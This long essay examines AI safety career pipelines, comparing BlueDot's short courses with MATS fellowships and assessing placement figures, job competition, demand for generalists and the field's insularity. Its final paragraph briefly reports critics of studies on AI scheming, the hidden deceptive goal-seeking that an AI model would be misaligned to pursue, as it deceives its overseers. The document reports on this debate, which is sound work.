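On 11 November 2026, Li-Lian Ang of BlueDot published a post with a different message, titled "Don't just get a job, solve the problem". BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* advises people entering the field to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from open jobs. Beard, by contrast, tells people to read job advertisements before they are ready to apply.

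BlueDot has revised the "career" part of its old promise more than the "fast" part. It still tells people to choose a problem and "get going", offers the five-day course, calls AGI Strategy a launchpad for a career in AI safety, and helps people find jobs. But it now hopes they will make a difference to a problem, since someone can get a job quickly without doing so. The new advice may also suit people who can't find a vacancy, if they have the money to support themselves. Grants are therefore much more important to BlueDot's approach than they were in 2023, when its graduates mostly needed an employer.

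In an interview published on 20 October, Erwan discussed why talent is the bottleneck in AI safety and estimated that two or three thousand people worked full-time on making AI go well. On 28 October, Chris Strahle published "If you are awesome at technical work, do talent", where "talent" means finding and developing other people. Someone who follows that advice delays direct work in the hope of adding several workers later, though recruiting can produce results much sooner than a doctorate.

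### BlueDot's reasons for the changes

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, two weeks after the first five-day course ended, so the announcement cannot explain the course. BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI* already described AI's risks and opportunities as "evolving at unprecedented speed". This is advertising copy, so it is weak evidence of what staff debated, but it does show that BlueDot linked faster courses to faster progress before the announcement.

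BlueDot attributed its broader range of courses to o3 more clearly than it did its other changes, but it had already intended to expand. BlueDot Impact's *Product Manager*, a 2024 job advertisement, included a plan to add courses in 2025. The new model may well have made that expansion larger and changed its subjects.

BlueDot explained several other changes without mentioning forecasts. It planned monthly courses for 2024 because it had automated much of the administration, including moving students between groups, which used to take staff five or ten minutes per student. Staff reworked the projects after seeing how earlier participants fared. BlueDot added grants and placement because of a similar lesson, which it stated as "training alone isn't enough".

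Employers' needs explain some of the rest. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, BlueDot Impact's invitation to an online event, described the field's biggest shortage as people such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders. Research vacancies drew dozens of qualified applicants, but others often drew only a few. Like the vacancies behind 80,000 Hours' wider advice, this shortage does not depend on an AGI forecast.

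BlueDot's targets show the influence of short timelines most clearly. In the post about founders, BlueDot estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and said the field needed 100,000 by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes. The workforce would have to more than double every year. Erwan's October 2026 estimate of two or three thousand suggests that growth so far has been much slower. Without an early forecast, BlueDot probably wouldn't have set that deadline or built its main introductory course around AGI.

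Funding from Open Philanthropy made BlueDot's larger plans possible. BlueDot received $25 million in July 2025, when it had four full-time staff, according to a BlueDot Impact job advertisement. In the same advertisement, BlueDot set goals for 2027 of training about 100,000 people a year through the two-hour course and placing more than 4,000 in AI safety work. In 2024, it raised $5 million and trained 3,500 people.

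## MATS and the training of researchers under uncertain timelines

While BlueDot cut its introductory course to five days, MATS has kept its fellowship at ten to twelve weeks and now offers longer funding afterwards. Its co-director, Ryan Kidd, has spoken publicly several times since 2024 about when AGI might arrive, so readers can compare his expectations with what MATS did.

### From application to next job

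Applicants choose one or more broad research areas (tracks) and fill in a general form that takes an hour or two. For some tracks, MATS then sets standardised tests. People who pass apply to streams, each with one or more mentors and its own research agenda. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, applying to a stream is much like applying to PhD supervisors.

Many mentors add their own tests. In January 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd gave the example of Neel Nanda, who studies how AI models work internally and asks applicants to spend ten hours finding something interesting about a model, then present it to him. Applicants need no experience in AI safety, but Kidd advises them to take a BlueDot course first and to have some research to show.

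Mentors compete for places too. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd said that 275 people had applied to mentor in one summer programme. About 30 advisers, mostly senior researchers and heads of organisations, reviewed the applications. MATS accepted roughly the top 10%, rejected the bottom 40%, and chose among the rest based partly on earlier fellows' ratings and partly on the need to cover neglected topics. Kidd calls the system a chain of trust, in which experts pick the mentors and the mentors pick the fellows.

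Fellows normally work 40 hours a week, mostly in Berkeley or London. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet a research manager, who helps them plan the project and get past obstacles. In Anthropic's stream, researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try them before saying which they prefer. Halfway through the programme, fellows usually submit a research plan explaining which danger from AI they are addressing, how their work might reduce it, and what they will do next. They present their results at a symposium in the final days.

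The autumn 2026 fellowship pays fellows $5,000 a month and provides another $8,000 a month for computing, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. MATS also covers housing, meals and travel, so a software engineer can find out whether research suits her without spending her savings.

After the main programme, fellows can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funded research, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of applicants. Others go straight to a job. Fellows in Anthropic's stream often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. MATS staff also recommend fellows to employers, based partly on their research plans. Kidd warned that being a fellow is often not enough to get hired without a strong piece of research.

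### Growth since 2023

MATS began with a pilot for five people, including Kidd. Its first full-scale programme, Summer 2022, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. The table compares the Summer 2023 programme with the two most recent, including Summer 2026, the largest so far.

| | Summer 2023 | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 60 | 120 | No figure given |
| Mentors | 15 | 100 | No figure given |
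| Main programme | 4 weeks of remote training, then 8 weeks of research in Berkeley | 12 weeks in Berkeley and London | 10 weeks in Berkeley and London |
| Extension | About 4 months | 6–12 months | 6–12 months |
| Research | 12 areas, including evaluations, interpretability and agent foundations | Streams on similar topics, plus governance and cybersecurity | Seven tracks: empirical, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building |

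The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows. There were four fellows per mentor in summer 2023 and 1.2 in summer 2026, though some projects now have several mentors. Rocket, Gil and colleagues wrote in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (2023) that mentors' time was the main limit on how many good candidates MATS could take. MATS was also short of money that summer.

In autumn 2026 MATS moved to three fellowships a year. It said it wanted to expand the field's capacity for research and training, and did not mention AGI timelines.

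The full route has become longer. Someone who took every stage in 2023 finished about seven months after starting, whereas a fellow who began in September 2026 could continue for nine to fifteen months. An organisation planning mainly for AGI in 2028 might have shortened the route instead. However, the change is only weak evidence about MATS's expectations, because fellows do useful safety research throughout the extension, even though it delays a permanent job.

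### Kidd's AGI dates and what he concluded from them

The notes for Kidd's October 2023 interview on the AGI Show list Cotra's forecast and Epoch's data on AI trends as further reading, but don't give Kidd's own date for AGI. MATS's retrospective on that summer, which he co-wrote, described a "portfolio approach" to choosing mentors, in which MATS would support a range of research bets so that some might help even if others failed, and would leave room for ideas that could change the field's direction. MATS asked five questions about each potential mentor, including how much their research might reduce catastrophic risk and what they would do without MATS, but none about when AGI would arrive.

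In a 2024 talk to a Japanese research network, Kidd did give a date, September 2031, which was then the Metaculus forecast for strong AGI. Among other things, a system would have to pass for human in a two-hour conversation with people trying to catch it out to qualify as strong AGI. Kidd concluded that the field needed to grow much faster. He said that making AI safe might take 90,000 scientists and engineers if it was as hard as the Apollo programme, and that the field was growing by 28% a year. At that rate, the 300 technical researchers Hilton estimated for 2022 would grow to only about 2,800 by 2031.

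Kidd also described three futures, taken from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Private companies build AGI, governments take over, or progress stalls for more than ten years, which would leave time for slow work on AI with strong mathematical guarantees of safety. When someone asked what a new organisation should do if AGI might come in 2027, he suggested working towards international agreements, running introductory courses in Japanese and opening an office for researchers. The courses and the office would have had little time to produce researchers by 2027, so his answer was closer to a general growth plan than an emergency plan.

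By January 2026 the Metaculus date for AGI had moved to mid-2033. Kidd thought this was a reasonable central estimate, though he would not have bet against 2030, the average of several forecasts that someone else had compiled. He cited a 20% chance of AGI by 2028 and said people should "front load" their concern towards the years before 2033. He concluded that MATS should keep a broad portfolio, like an index fund.

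Kidd's preferred forecast therefore put AGI about seven years away both times. Metaculus forecasts had fallen steeply before his 2024 talk, and over the next year and a half the date moved later by slightly more than that. Anyone who followed that forecast as Kidd did had little new reason to hurry in 2025, the year 80,000 Hours announced its change.

Kidd's advice to individuals was more patient than MATS's emphasis on early scenarios might suggest. Asked on Into AI Safety what he would tell someone who wanted to help but didn't know how, he said to "stop anchoring on timelines". He said some experienced people could contribute before 2027, but many others could not, and they had time for a PhD or a job in government before 2033. He added that AGI arrives after 2033 in half of all futures. The host, Jacob Haimes, pointed out that this was only what Metaculus forecasters believed, and Kidd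 accepted the correction. His advice to beginners follows the same reasoning as Todd's comparison of the graduate and the official, and doesn't depend on the figure being exactly half.

### Continuity in the choice of research

MATS kept its strategy when 80,000 Hours announced a new one in 2025. It had concentrated on AI from the start and had no work on other causes to give up. Its mix of research was in place by 2023 and has changed less since then than the names of the tracks. In summer 2023, evaluations and demonstrations made up about a third of final projects and interpretability about a fifth. In January 2026, Kidd put evaluations at 27% of the current programme and interpretability at 26%, so the two together still accounted for just over half. Governance's share had barely moved in two years.

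Kidd said MATS picks the people it can most quickly turn into research leads and field-builders, even if others would gain more from the programme. His reason was that mentors are scarce and fellows can later become mentors. That kind of growth takes years to produce results, so it makes most sense if AGI is not imminent.

Forecasts may have influenced MATS through its funders. Kidd recalled that Open Philanthropy discussed the choice of research with MATS more closely in the early days, before "everyone just woke up to the nearness of AGI" and more money arrived. Shorter timelines probably helped MATS fund its larger cohorts but, by Kidd's account, had much less influence on what the fellows study.

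### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

MATS describes three types of worker that employers need. Connectors turn theoretical arguments about AI risk into new lines of research, as Paul Christiano has done. Iterators develop an existing line through experiments and need good judgement about which ones to run. Amplifiers make other people more productive, often by managing a research team, and have enough technical knowledge to follow the work.

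The types come from a study MATS carried out in the winter and spring of 2024. Kidd writes in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* that MATS held 31 interviews of 30 to 120 minutes. He later described the interviewees as lab leads and hiring managers, but they also included funders, social scientists, strategists and policy experts. The interviews were anonymous, and MATS published its own summary of their common themes, so readers can't tell how many actual employers held each view.

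Safety teams at the largest AI developers most wanted experienced iterators to work through a backlog of experiments. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* reports that organisations with fewer than 10 staff also looked for iterators, while those with 10 to 30 most wanted amplifiers. Few employers advertised for connectors. Kidd says this is because anyone good at the role is already well known and probably runs an organisation.

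In January 2026 Kidd said iterators were still the most sought-after type overall, but he expected amplifiers to overtake them within a year or two. AI coding tools were reducing the technical skill researchers needed, which made management the scarcer ability. He had heard of an Anthropic manager with 18 people reporting to them. Teams like that want recruits who can soon manage others, and Kidd thinks this is why many people retrain for a while and still can't find a job. His prediction depends on how quickly the tools improve, not on when AGI arrives.

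80,000 Hours' surveys, which found senior managers hardest to hire, support part of this. But nobody has repeated the 2024 interviews with the same employers, so Kidd's account of the change rests on what he hears from people in the field. MATS has since extended its interviews to policy and governance jobs, but it spoke to fewer people and calls the results impressions rather than a quantitative study.

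Kidd said that relatively few former MATS fellows had become amplifiers and that the field had no good way of training people for the role. He distinguishes amplifiers from operations staff, whom MATS has no trouble attracting. It recently hired only 2–3% of applicants for its operations jobs. The shortage of generalists that BlueDot describes may therefore be mainly a shortage of people who combine management with technical knowledge.

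### A stream for founders

The founding and field-building track, new in autumn 2026, is MATS's clearest move beyond research. BlueDot's Dewi Erwan leads one of its streams from the San Francisco Bay Area. MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* lists two kinds of project for fellows.

The first is to start a company working on AI safety or security. A fellow imagines how AI might develop and what could go wrong, then picks one threat and looks for a remedy that suits her skills. By the end of the ten weeks, she should have a first strategy she can use to recruit co-founders and raise money. The second is to bring more capable people into the field. Erwan suggests recruiting from a particular group, such as winners of mathematics olympiads or members of elite military units, or running workshops on AI risk for policymakers. Fellows spend the first week or two choosing a project and the remaining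 weeks working on it.

Helping people found organisations was already one of MATS's aims in 2023, and about 10% of its alumni have co-founded startups, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. In the new stream, though, founding an organisation is the fellow's project, and fellows don't have to establish themselves as researchers first. Kidd had argued in an earlier post that the field gives founders too little credit compared with researchers. Some readers replied that the field didn't need more founders, or that founders should also be excellent researchers.

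The stream does not favour one AGI date, and Erwan's guidance lets fellows choose which timeline to plan for. A security company might have a product within a year, while a student recruited from a mathematics olympiad would probably need several years before contributing much.

### The objection about slow and conceptual research

A researcher with ten or twelve weeks has reason to choose an experiment that will finish on time. Haimes raised a related worry with Kidd, quoting a friend who thought the field was training paralegals instead of lawyers. The friend feared that programmes like MATS were producing many people who could carry out research but too few who could start new directions in a young field.

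Kidd replied that this underrated iterators, who have to form hypotheses and test them. He had been one as a physicist, working within established theories. He said that the leading connectors he talks to already have more ideas than they can pursue and want people to work on them. He argued that those who think the current ideas are all hopeless seldom explain how they would recognise a better one.

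One weakness of his evidence is that people who run successful research programmes will naturally want staff for them. Many of the advisers who choose MATS's mentors are in the same position. Kidd concedes that they may be biased, and MATS reserves some places for research it might otherwise overlook. The 2024 study may have had a similar bias. A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, objected that MATS had defined technical safety as work on the current type of AI, with a preference for theory grounded in experiments. That definition left little room for pure mathematics or careful philosophy, so the study was likely to find more demand for experimenters.

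MATS supports slower work. One summer 2026 stream studied when people can justifiably trust AI systems, and its mentor wanted applicants with philosophical and mathematical skill. The Alignment Research Center, which seeks a theoretical explanation of how neural networks behave, took mathematicians in both the summer and autumn programmes. With the extension, fellows can spend more than a year on such questions. But they have to submit a research plan about halfway through the first ten or twelve weeks, and MATS offers the extension to people who have already shown strong potential, both of which suit projects with early results.

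When The Cognitive Revolution's host asked whether someone who expected AGI in 2063 would be alone at MATS, Kidd said there was plenty of room for research with a distant payoff. Like Hobbhahn, he thought AI might take over much of the technical work, and that handing it over would be easier if people understood more beforehand. If he is right, slow research has some value even when timelines are short. He acknowledged that critics think any AI able to do that work would already be too dangerous to rely on.

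Haimes also complained that one or two former fellows he had met had excellent technical skills but struggled to form a hypothesis, test it rigorously and analyse the results. One or two cases are weak evidence, but fellows' ratings of themselves from 2023 suggest a similar gap. They scored the improvement in their technical skills at 7.2 out of 10, and their progress in explaining how their research would reduce risk at 5.9. But they rated their ability to adjust a research direction independently at 7.0, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had only learned to follow instructions.

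Kidd said the help fellows get with forming ideas varies widely between mentors, and that he had found no well-established method for teaching research judgement. People mostly acquire it by testing many hypotheses and seeing which are right. MATS can fit only a few such tests into a fellowship, and Kidd still thinks many people should stay at university and finish a PhD.

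## Whether fast entry leads to useful work

BlueDot and MATS both report that many of the people they trained now work on AI safety. These reports are the main evidence on whether a short course or fellowship leads to useful work, but they are easy to misread because they cover different groups of people and use different definitions of a good job.

### What the placement figures count

The most careful count in the table comes from BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, which follows participants in one course for about two years. The other figures come from BlueDot's home page, its post on the 2025 redesign, an 80,000 Hours review of careers in recruiting and training people for the field, and a MATS call for applications.

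| Source | Figure | Counted out of | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, on its 2022 course | 123 people, or 36% (printed as 37%) | 342 people offered a place | Roughly full-time work on AI safety in early 2024 |
| BlueDot Impact, 2025 | About 1,000, or 20% | About 5,000 people trained | A "high-impact" job, not defined |
| 80,000 Hours, spring 2026 | Nearly 1,000, or 14% | More than 7,000 people reached | A full-time AI safety role |
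| BlueDot Impact, home page in autumn 2026 | 25% | "Graduates", with no number | An "impactful" role within six months of finishing, not defined |
| MATS, recruiting for its ninth programme | 80% | Fellows who finished before 2025 | Work on AI safety or security |

If the claim on BlueDot's home page covered all 10,000 alumni, a quarter of them would be 2,500 people, about as many as Erwan thinks work full-time on making AI go well worldwide. So either "graduates" means a smaller group, or "impactful" covers much more than AI safety. About half the participants in the June 2024 course that Jones reviewed finished a project. If "graduates" means only people who finished one, then 25% of graduates is about one in eight participants, close to the share 80,000 Hours gives. But BlueDot defines neither word on the page, and a reader will probably take the 25% as her own chance of success.

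The number of alumni in good jobs stayed at about 1,000 between 2025 and spring 2026, while the number of people trained rose by about 2,000. Different definitions probably explain much of this, since BlueDot's count included policy and biosecurity while 80,000 Hours counted only AI safety. The newest participants also had little time to find work. The figures don't separate people who took a five-day course from those who took a three-month one, so they don't show whether the faster format works as well.

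80,000 Hours counted 24 placements through its headhunting and about 181 through its job board. These counts exclude people who changed careers after reading an article or talking to an adviser.

### One course followed for two years

BlueDot Impact received 450 applications for its 2022 course and offered 342 places. Staff judged from the application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In January 2024 they surveyed the alumni and searched their LinkedIn profiles, websites and blogs. They found 123 working on AI safety roughly full-time, so 105 people had moved into the field since applying.

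BlueDot then compared the plans on these people's forms with what they had done. Of the group, 85 had already wanted to work on AI safety and had some idea of how to do so. Another 20 had intended to do something else or had no career plan. BlueDot believes that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course, though its conclusion counts all 20. By its own estimate, then, at most about one in six of the 123 entered the field because of the course.

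BlueDot claims that the course helped the other 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them, but it doesn't say how much sooner. The time saved would matter a lot if timelines are short. Bringing 85 people into the field six months earlier would add more than 40 person-years of work, all of it early, when work is supposed to count most.

Participants' earlier plans are weak evidence of what they would have done without the course. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and AGI forecasts shortened sharply around the same time, so some people with no plans in January 2022 would have become interested anyway. People who apply for an alignment course are also more interested than most. Plans could also lead to an underestimate of the course's effect, since some of the 85 might have given up without it. BlueDot had forms from the 108 applicants it didn't accept, and could have looked them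 up in the same way to get a rough comparison group. Those who only just missed a place would have been especially useful.

The course was cheap enough to be worthwhile even if BlueDot has greatly overestimated its effect. It cost about £440 a student, or roughly £150,000 in total, which is £7,500 for each of the 20 careers. If it changed only five careers, the cost was £30,000 each. A donor could be happy with that, but someone deciding whether to quit her job needs to know how likely she is to find work.

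80,000 Hours argues for donating to BlueDot as a whole. It reasons that even if the courses made each of nearly 1,000 people only about 10% more likely to join the field, that would be equivalent to nearly 100 careers. The 10% is a hypothetical figure. It is in line with BlueDot's estimate for 2022, but that estimate came from the kind of self-assessment just described.

If Erwan's estimate of the field is right, BlueDot's alumni now make up a third to a half of it. A high placement rate is then less impressive than it sounds, because the course has become a normal step for people who were going to enter the field anyway. BlueDot also tells applicants in *Technical AI Safety* that it scouts for high-potential participants and introduces them to hiring managers. Those introductions may be the most valuable thing it offers, but they go to the people who were already most likely to be hired.

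### What became of MATS fellows

MATS's 80% is far above anything BlueDot reports, as expected for a programme that accepts few applicants and gives them months of full-time research. The figure covers a broad range of work. More than 200 of these alumni are at organisations ranging from Redwood Research and METR to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. People in the field disagree about whether safety jobs at the companies building AGI reduce the danger. One forum commenter had seen people worry that MATS mainly gives very able people the skills to work for xAI.

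A late 2025 survey by MATS is more detailed but less reliable. It drew voluntary responses from 123 former fellows, about a quarter of the 450 or more MATS had trained. According to the unsigned write-up, successful alumni were more likely to respond, so the results are best read as an upper bound. Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. Of the 18 respondents from the latest programme covered, 94% were at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI developer, so either the categories overlap almost completely or someone coded them wrongly.

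Asked how MATS had helped, respondents to the same survey most often cited better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The write-up's conclusion that connections and credentials mattered more than skills is true only if the last three are added together. If that conclusion is right, MATS helps fellows partly by moving them ahead of other candidates for the same jobs, which benefits them more than it benefits the field.

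Founders can say more about cause and effect, but they are also guessing. In MATS's 2024 study of its alumni, one respondent wrote that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Another began their answer about MATS's influence on Timaeus with "Very hard to say".

Kidd has argued that critics compare MATS with the wrong alternative. When MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, many of those it rejected were very capable researchers or engineers who couldn't find anything better to do. Without such programmes, he wrote, junior researchers would get a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. This is a good reason to think MATS as a whole adds something. But because the rejected applicants were so strong, someone nearly as good would have replaced any one fellow who stayed away, so each fellow's own contribution is smaller than her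 output. Kidd added that an independent analysis by a capable team would obviously be better than an internal one.

MATS has the data for a fair comparison. According to an unsigned analysis of applications to MATS (2026), about 120 people got offers for summer 2026 and about 63 others went on the waiting list. Information in the applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the programme. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but, in three programmes in a row, did not predict mentors' ratings. This is partly to be expected, because the people admitted had mostly done well on the test, so their scores varied little. Still, if luck plays a large part in who gets in near the cut-off, comparing the last people admitted with the first people on the waiting list a few years later would show what effect the fellowship had.

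Getting a job also doesn't mean that someone does useful work. The closest to a direct measure is mentors' ratings of fellows, which averaged 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 in four successive programmes, with about a quarter to a third of fellows rated as high quality. Mentors tended to give each fellow similar marks on all four criteria, which suggests that the marks reflect an overall impression more than separate judgements. MATS also counts over 200 papers with more than 12,300 citations. Other researchers evidently read this work, but citations can't show whether it made any AI system safer.

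### Competition for places

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that applications to MATS had risen roughly twentyfold in three years, and that the program was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (2025) put the growth at 70% a year, which is only about fivefold over three years.

The starting year could explain the difference. MATS accepted about a third of its applicants for summer 2022 and had 31 fellows, so it can't have had many more than 100 applicants. The 2,200 who applied for summer 2026 are close to twenty times that number. For summer 2023, MATS had 461 applicants, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Applications have grown a little less than fivefold since then. Either way, a newcomer's chances of getting in are much worse than when Hilton recommended MATS in 2023. The acceptance rate fell from 15% that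 summer to 4.3% in summer 2025. The 120 offers for summer 2026 come to about 5.5% of applicants, so the decline may have stopped.

Other programmes also attract many applicants. 80,000 Hours reports that one round of a three-month policy fellowship at IAPS, a think tank, drew thousands of applications. Kidd, citing Josh Landes, said applications to BlueDot were growing 4.7-fold each year, though BlueDot can add places on an online course far more easily than MATS can add mentors.

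People who get a fellowship still have to compete for a job afterwards. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that recruit and train people for AI safety, estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counted 620 full-time technical staff in the field. At the 28% annual growth rate Kidd cited in 2024, that workforce would add about 170 jobs in a year. The comparison is rough, because some fellows study policy, some will go back to university, and some hold more than one fellowship. But the gap is large enough that many fellows who want a technical safety job soon won't get one unless hiring speeds up a great deal.

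### Quick moves and long searches

Individual accounts add detail to these numbers, but they can't show how common each outcome is. For example, the software engineer who found an AI policy job within three months had volunteered at a French AI safety group. The group's director got in touch when an acquaintance needed someone to run an event. The engineer had already seen the job advertised and ignored it. The work was mostly event production with little supervision, and it was the hardest job the engineer had ever done. About a year later, the contracts had ended and the engineer was looking for a new project.

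*15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* is by someone who ran a school in Abu Dhabi for ten years, worked in evaluation and consulting, and then took about a year to find a full-time AI safety role.

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) described her search for work in the field. She is a freelance web designer who came across AI in Context's film about *AI 2027* in late 2025, and is the kind of viewer 80,000 Hours hoped to reach. She took an introductory course on effective altruism, had calls with two advisory services, redesigned websites for two AI safety organisations without pay, went to a conference in London, and finished BlueDot's short course. After six months of treating her paid work "like a side project", she had promising leads but no contract.

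Several experienced people replied that they recognised this. Karen Maria Alston had watched professionals spend months learning and volunteering before giving up, and her own career mentor was leaving the field because she needed an income. Cathy Bogaart, who had more than 20 years in communications and had already worked for AI safety organisations, had also heard that the field needed her skills but hadn't found that demand. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience called entering AI safety the most complicated career transition they had made.

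People who write about their careers on a forum are an unusual group, because those who entered the field quickly want to encourage others and those still looking for work have a reason to be visible. But in all their accounts, contacts and unpaid work mattered more than finishing a course, and people who could afford to work for nothing had an advantage.

### The case for generalists

In 2026 several organisations shared BlueDot's view that the field's worst shortage was of generalists. 80,000 Hours gave the example of a think tank that had thousands of applicants for its fellowship but only a few qualified applicants for a job helping to run it. Kairos and Constellation expected about 300 non-research fellows in 2026, compared with 2,000 in research. Most people on Kairos's own fellowship for university organisers had gone on to pursue research.

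Some advocates go further and say that each additional researcher now adds less than before, particularly outside the strongest tenth. They think the field already has more good ideas than people to carry them out, and that AI may automate safety research sooner than it automates managing people. They also blame anxiety about short timelines and the growth of research fellowships for drawing people away from these roles. If they are right, advice to hurry has worsened the shortage in these roles, because newcomers in a hurry take the clearest route, which leads to research.

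Employers' stated needs support the first half of this argument better than the second. The surveys that 80,000 Hours cites fit the first half, and so does its job board. Research was the most common requirement on the board but appeared in only 43% of postings, while about 87% of the year's fellows are in research programmes. However, MATS accepts a smaller share of applicants for its operations jobs than for its fellowship.

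The two findings are compatible if employers are short of a particular kind of generalist. 80,000 Hours says that some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. The best candidate can then be much better than the second best. Employers may therefore struggle to fill these jobs even though most applicants find them hard to get.

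The claim about falling returns is weaker. When there is a queue of qualified applicants, one more junior researcher will mostly displace someone else, but the queue is not evidence that the same is true of senior researchers, whom the field needs to supervise the juniors. The point about automation depends on a forecast, and Todd draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar one. He expects research skills to gain value until shortly before AI can do the whole job. The advocates were also recruiting for their own generalist programme at the time, which doesn't make them wrong but does give them an interest in the conclusion.

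Commenters on *AI safety is maturing* also disagreed about how much such a person has to know about AI safety. DW11, a reader of Marais's post, understood why a research fellowship would test applicants' commitment but not why a web designer or a personnel manager should have to prove it at such length. Others answered that people without a background in AI safety communicate badly with colleagues or miss good opportunities. Mark Aiken suggested that employers offer short paid contracts, for instance to write a communications strategy, so that both sides could find out whether the person suited the work. Marais liked the idea, which would replace some of the unpaid work with paid work.

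### Whether advisers are candid about the odds

DW11 also wanted people to stop saying that AI safety is "bottlenecked on generalists", or at least to say that it is short of highly skilled generalists. They wrote that if demand were so great, nobody would need to work unpaid for months to get a job, and that this made the field sound more like publishing.

Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, took this seriously and explained why it was difficult. He said that calling a job "senior" puts off talented young people, because the word also implies years of service. Telling people to apply if they can do a certain task mostly tests their confidence, and asking for people who have already done it excludes too many. Referrals from people he trusts work well, but relying on them means he never hires anyone from outside his circle. He agreed with Marais that "write publicly" is poor advice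 for most of these jobs, and would tell applicants to show clear success in the kind of work they want to do.

Much of the published guidance contains warnings about the difficulty of pursuing an AI safety career. Hilton wrote in 2023 that jobs were hard to get, and Beard's three-month guide says that some people will need an intermediate job first. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells readers to expect training and job hunting to take about a year, with no clear path to a job. 80,000 Hours' review of field-building lists few obvious entry points and weaker career capital outside AI safety among the drawbacks.

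The complaint is stronger when applied to what people hear first. BlueDot's home page gives a success rate without saying which people it covers. Both advisory services Marais called confirmed that the field needed her skills, although she seldom saw them listed on job boards. Hearing that the field needs people like her gives a listener almost no information about her own chances, even if it's true, and a warning deep in a long article doesn't correct the impression.

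Publishing figures on applications and outcomes would help more than further warnings. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that every application form state how many people applied last time and how many got in. BlueDot could similarly report how many of its participants were looking for AI safety work, how many found it within six months, and how many it lost track of.

BlueDot Impact offers career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave their jobs to enter the field. These grants directly address Alston's worry that long unpaid searches select for people who can afford them. But a grant only gives someone more time to look, and if hundreds of people apply for the same post, it may just delay the disappointment.

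## Whether the advice relies too much on one forecast and one community

Two advisory services told Marais that the field needed her skills. Their agreement is stronger evidence than a single opinion only if they reached their views independently, and in a field this small they may not have. The AGI forecasts behind the advice to hurry may not be independent of each other either.

### How newcomers pick up the field's views

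A newcomer who follows the published advice keeps meeting the same ideas. Beard recommends 80,000 Hours' reading list and BlueDot's curricula. BlueDot's main course assigns Todd's case for AGI by 2030, which 80,000 Hours also published. At conferences she meets people who have read the same things, and employers then ask her how fast she expects AI to progress. Beard calls deferring to experts a skill and says that newcomers can hold their own views loosely. That is sensible for one person with no background in the subject, but if thousands of people defer to the same few experts, their agreement provides almost no evidence beyond the experts' own judgment.

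Mild self-selection could make sceptics of short AGI forecasts a minority in the field, even if nobody turns them away or changes their minds. To take invented numbers, suppose that half the people who first read about AI safety expect AGI by 2035 and half don't, and that the sceptics are a fifth less likely to continue at each of three steps: taking a course, going to a conference and getting hired. Only about a third of the people hired would then be sceptics.

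One graduate of BlueDot's AGI Strategy course, a microbiologist who works on science and innovation in Nigeria, thought that many discussions of AGI strategy assume strong institutions, reliable infrastructure and coordinated government, which much of the world lacks. Their own project was an early-warning system for disease in places with no wastewater network to monitor. They liked how the course treated AGI as a problem of incentives and institutions, and how it made people turn ideas into projects. They later wrote that nobody in biosecurity had shown interest, and that the community seemed biased towards certain kinds of people and places, but they still recommended taking the course with a group. Someone who labels Korean-language data for AI safety tests replied that the tests have a similar flaw, because their criteria don't carry over reliably even to Korean.

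Neither of them objected to the course's AGI dates, so reading a wider range of forecasts would not resolve their complaint. Two people are too few to show how common that complaint is.

### Funders, employers and friends

Transformer traced the close connections between the field's organisations. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours and, under its old name, was a major funder of BlueDot. It has given more than $205 million to work on transformative AI since January 2024. A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for MATS and similar programmes. METR, whose measurements are used in many AGI forecasts, has hired people from 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving. Many researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where their friends and partners often work at the same organisations or at AI companies. Transformer disclosed in the article that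 it gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving.

Personal connections also help people get hired. Alex Altair, who had been choosing people for his research team, Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he knew than to vet a stranger from the internet.

There is some evidence that these ties affect what people study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers associated with them. Academics who study language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability kept reinventing existing methods. Interpretability made up about a quarter of MATS's programme in January 2026, so if Hendrycks is right, many new researchers have followed the judgement of a few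 people. But the topic may instead have become popular because it is promising.

Another group of researchers worried about studies of scheming. They pointed out that most of these papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors, who belong to a community that has long argued AGI could arrive soon. They thought such people might read too much into an AI system's odd behaviour, as hopeful scientists did with apes in language research fifty years ago. The critics took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted more rigorous experiments.

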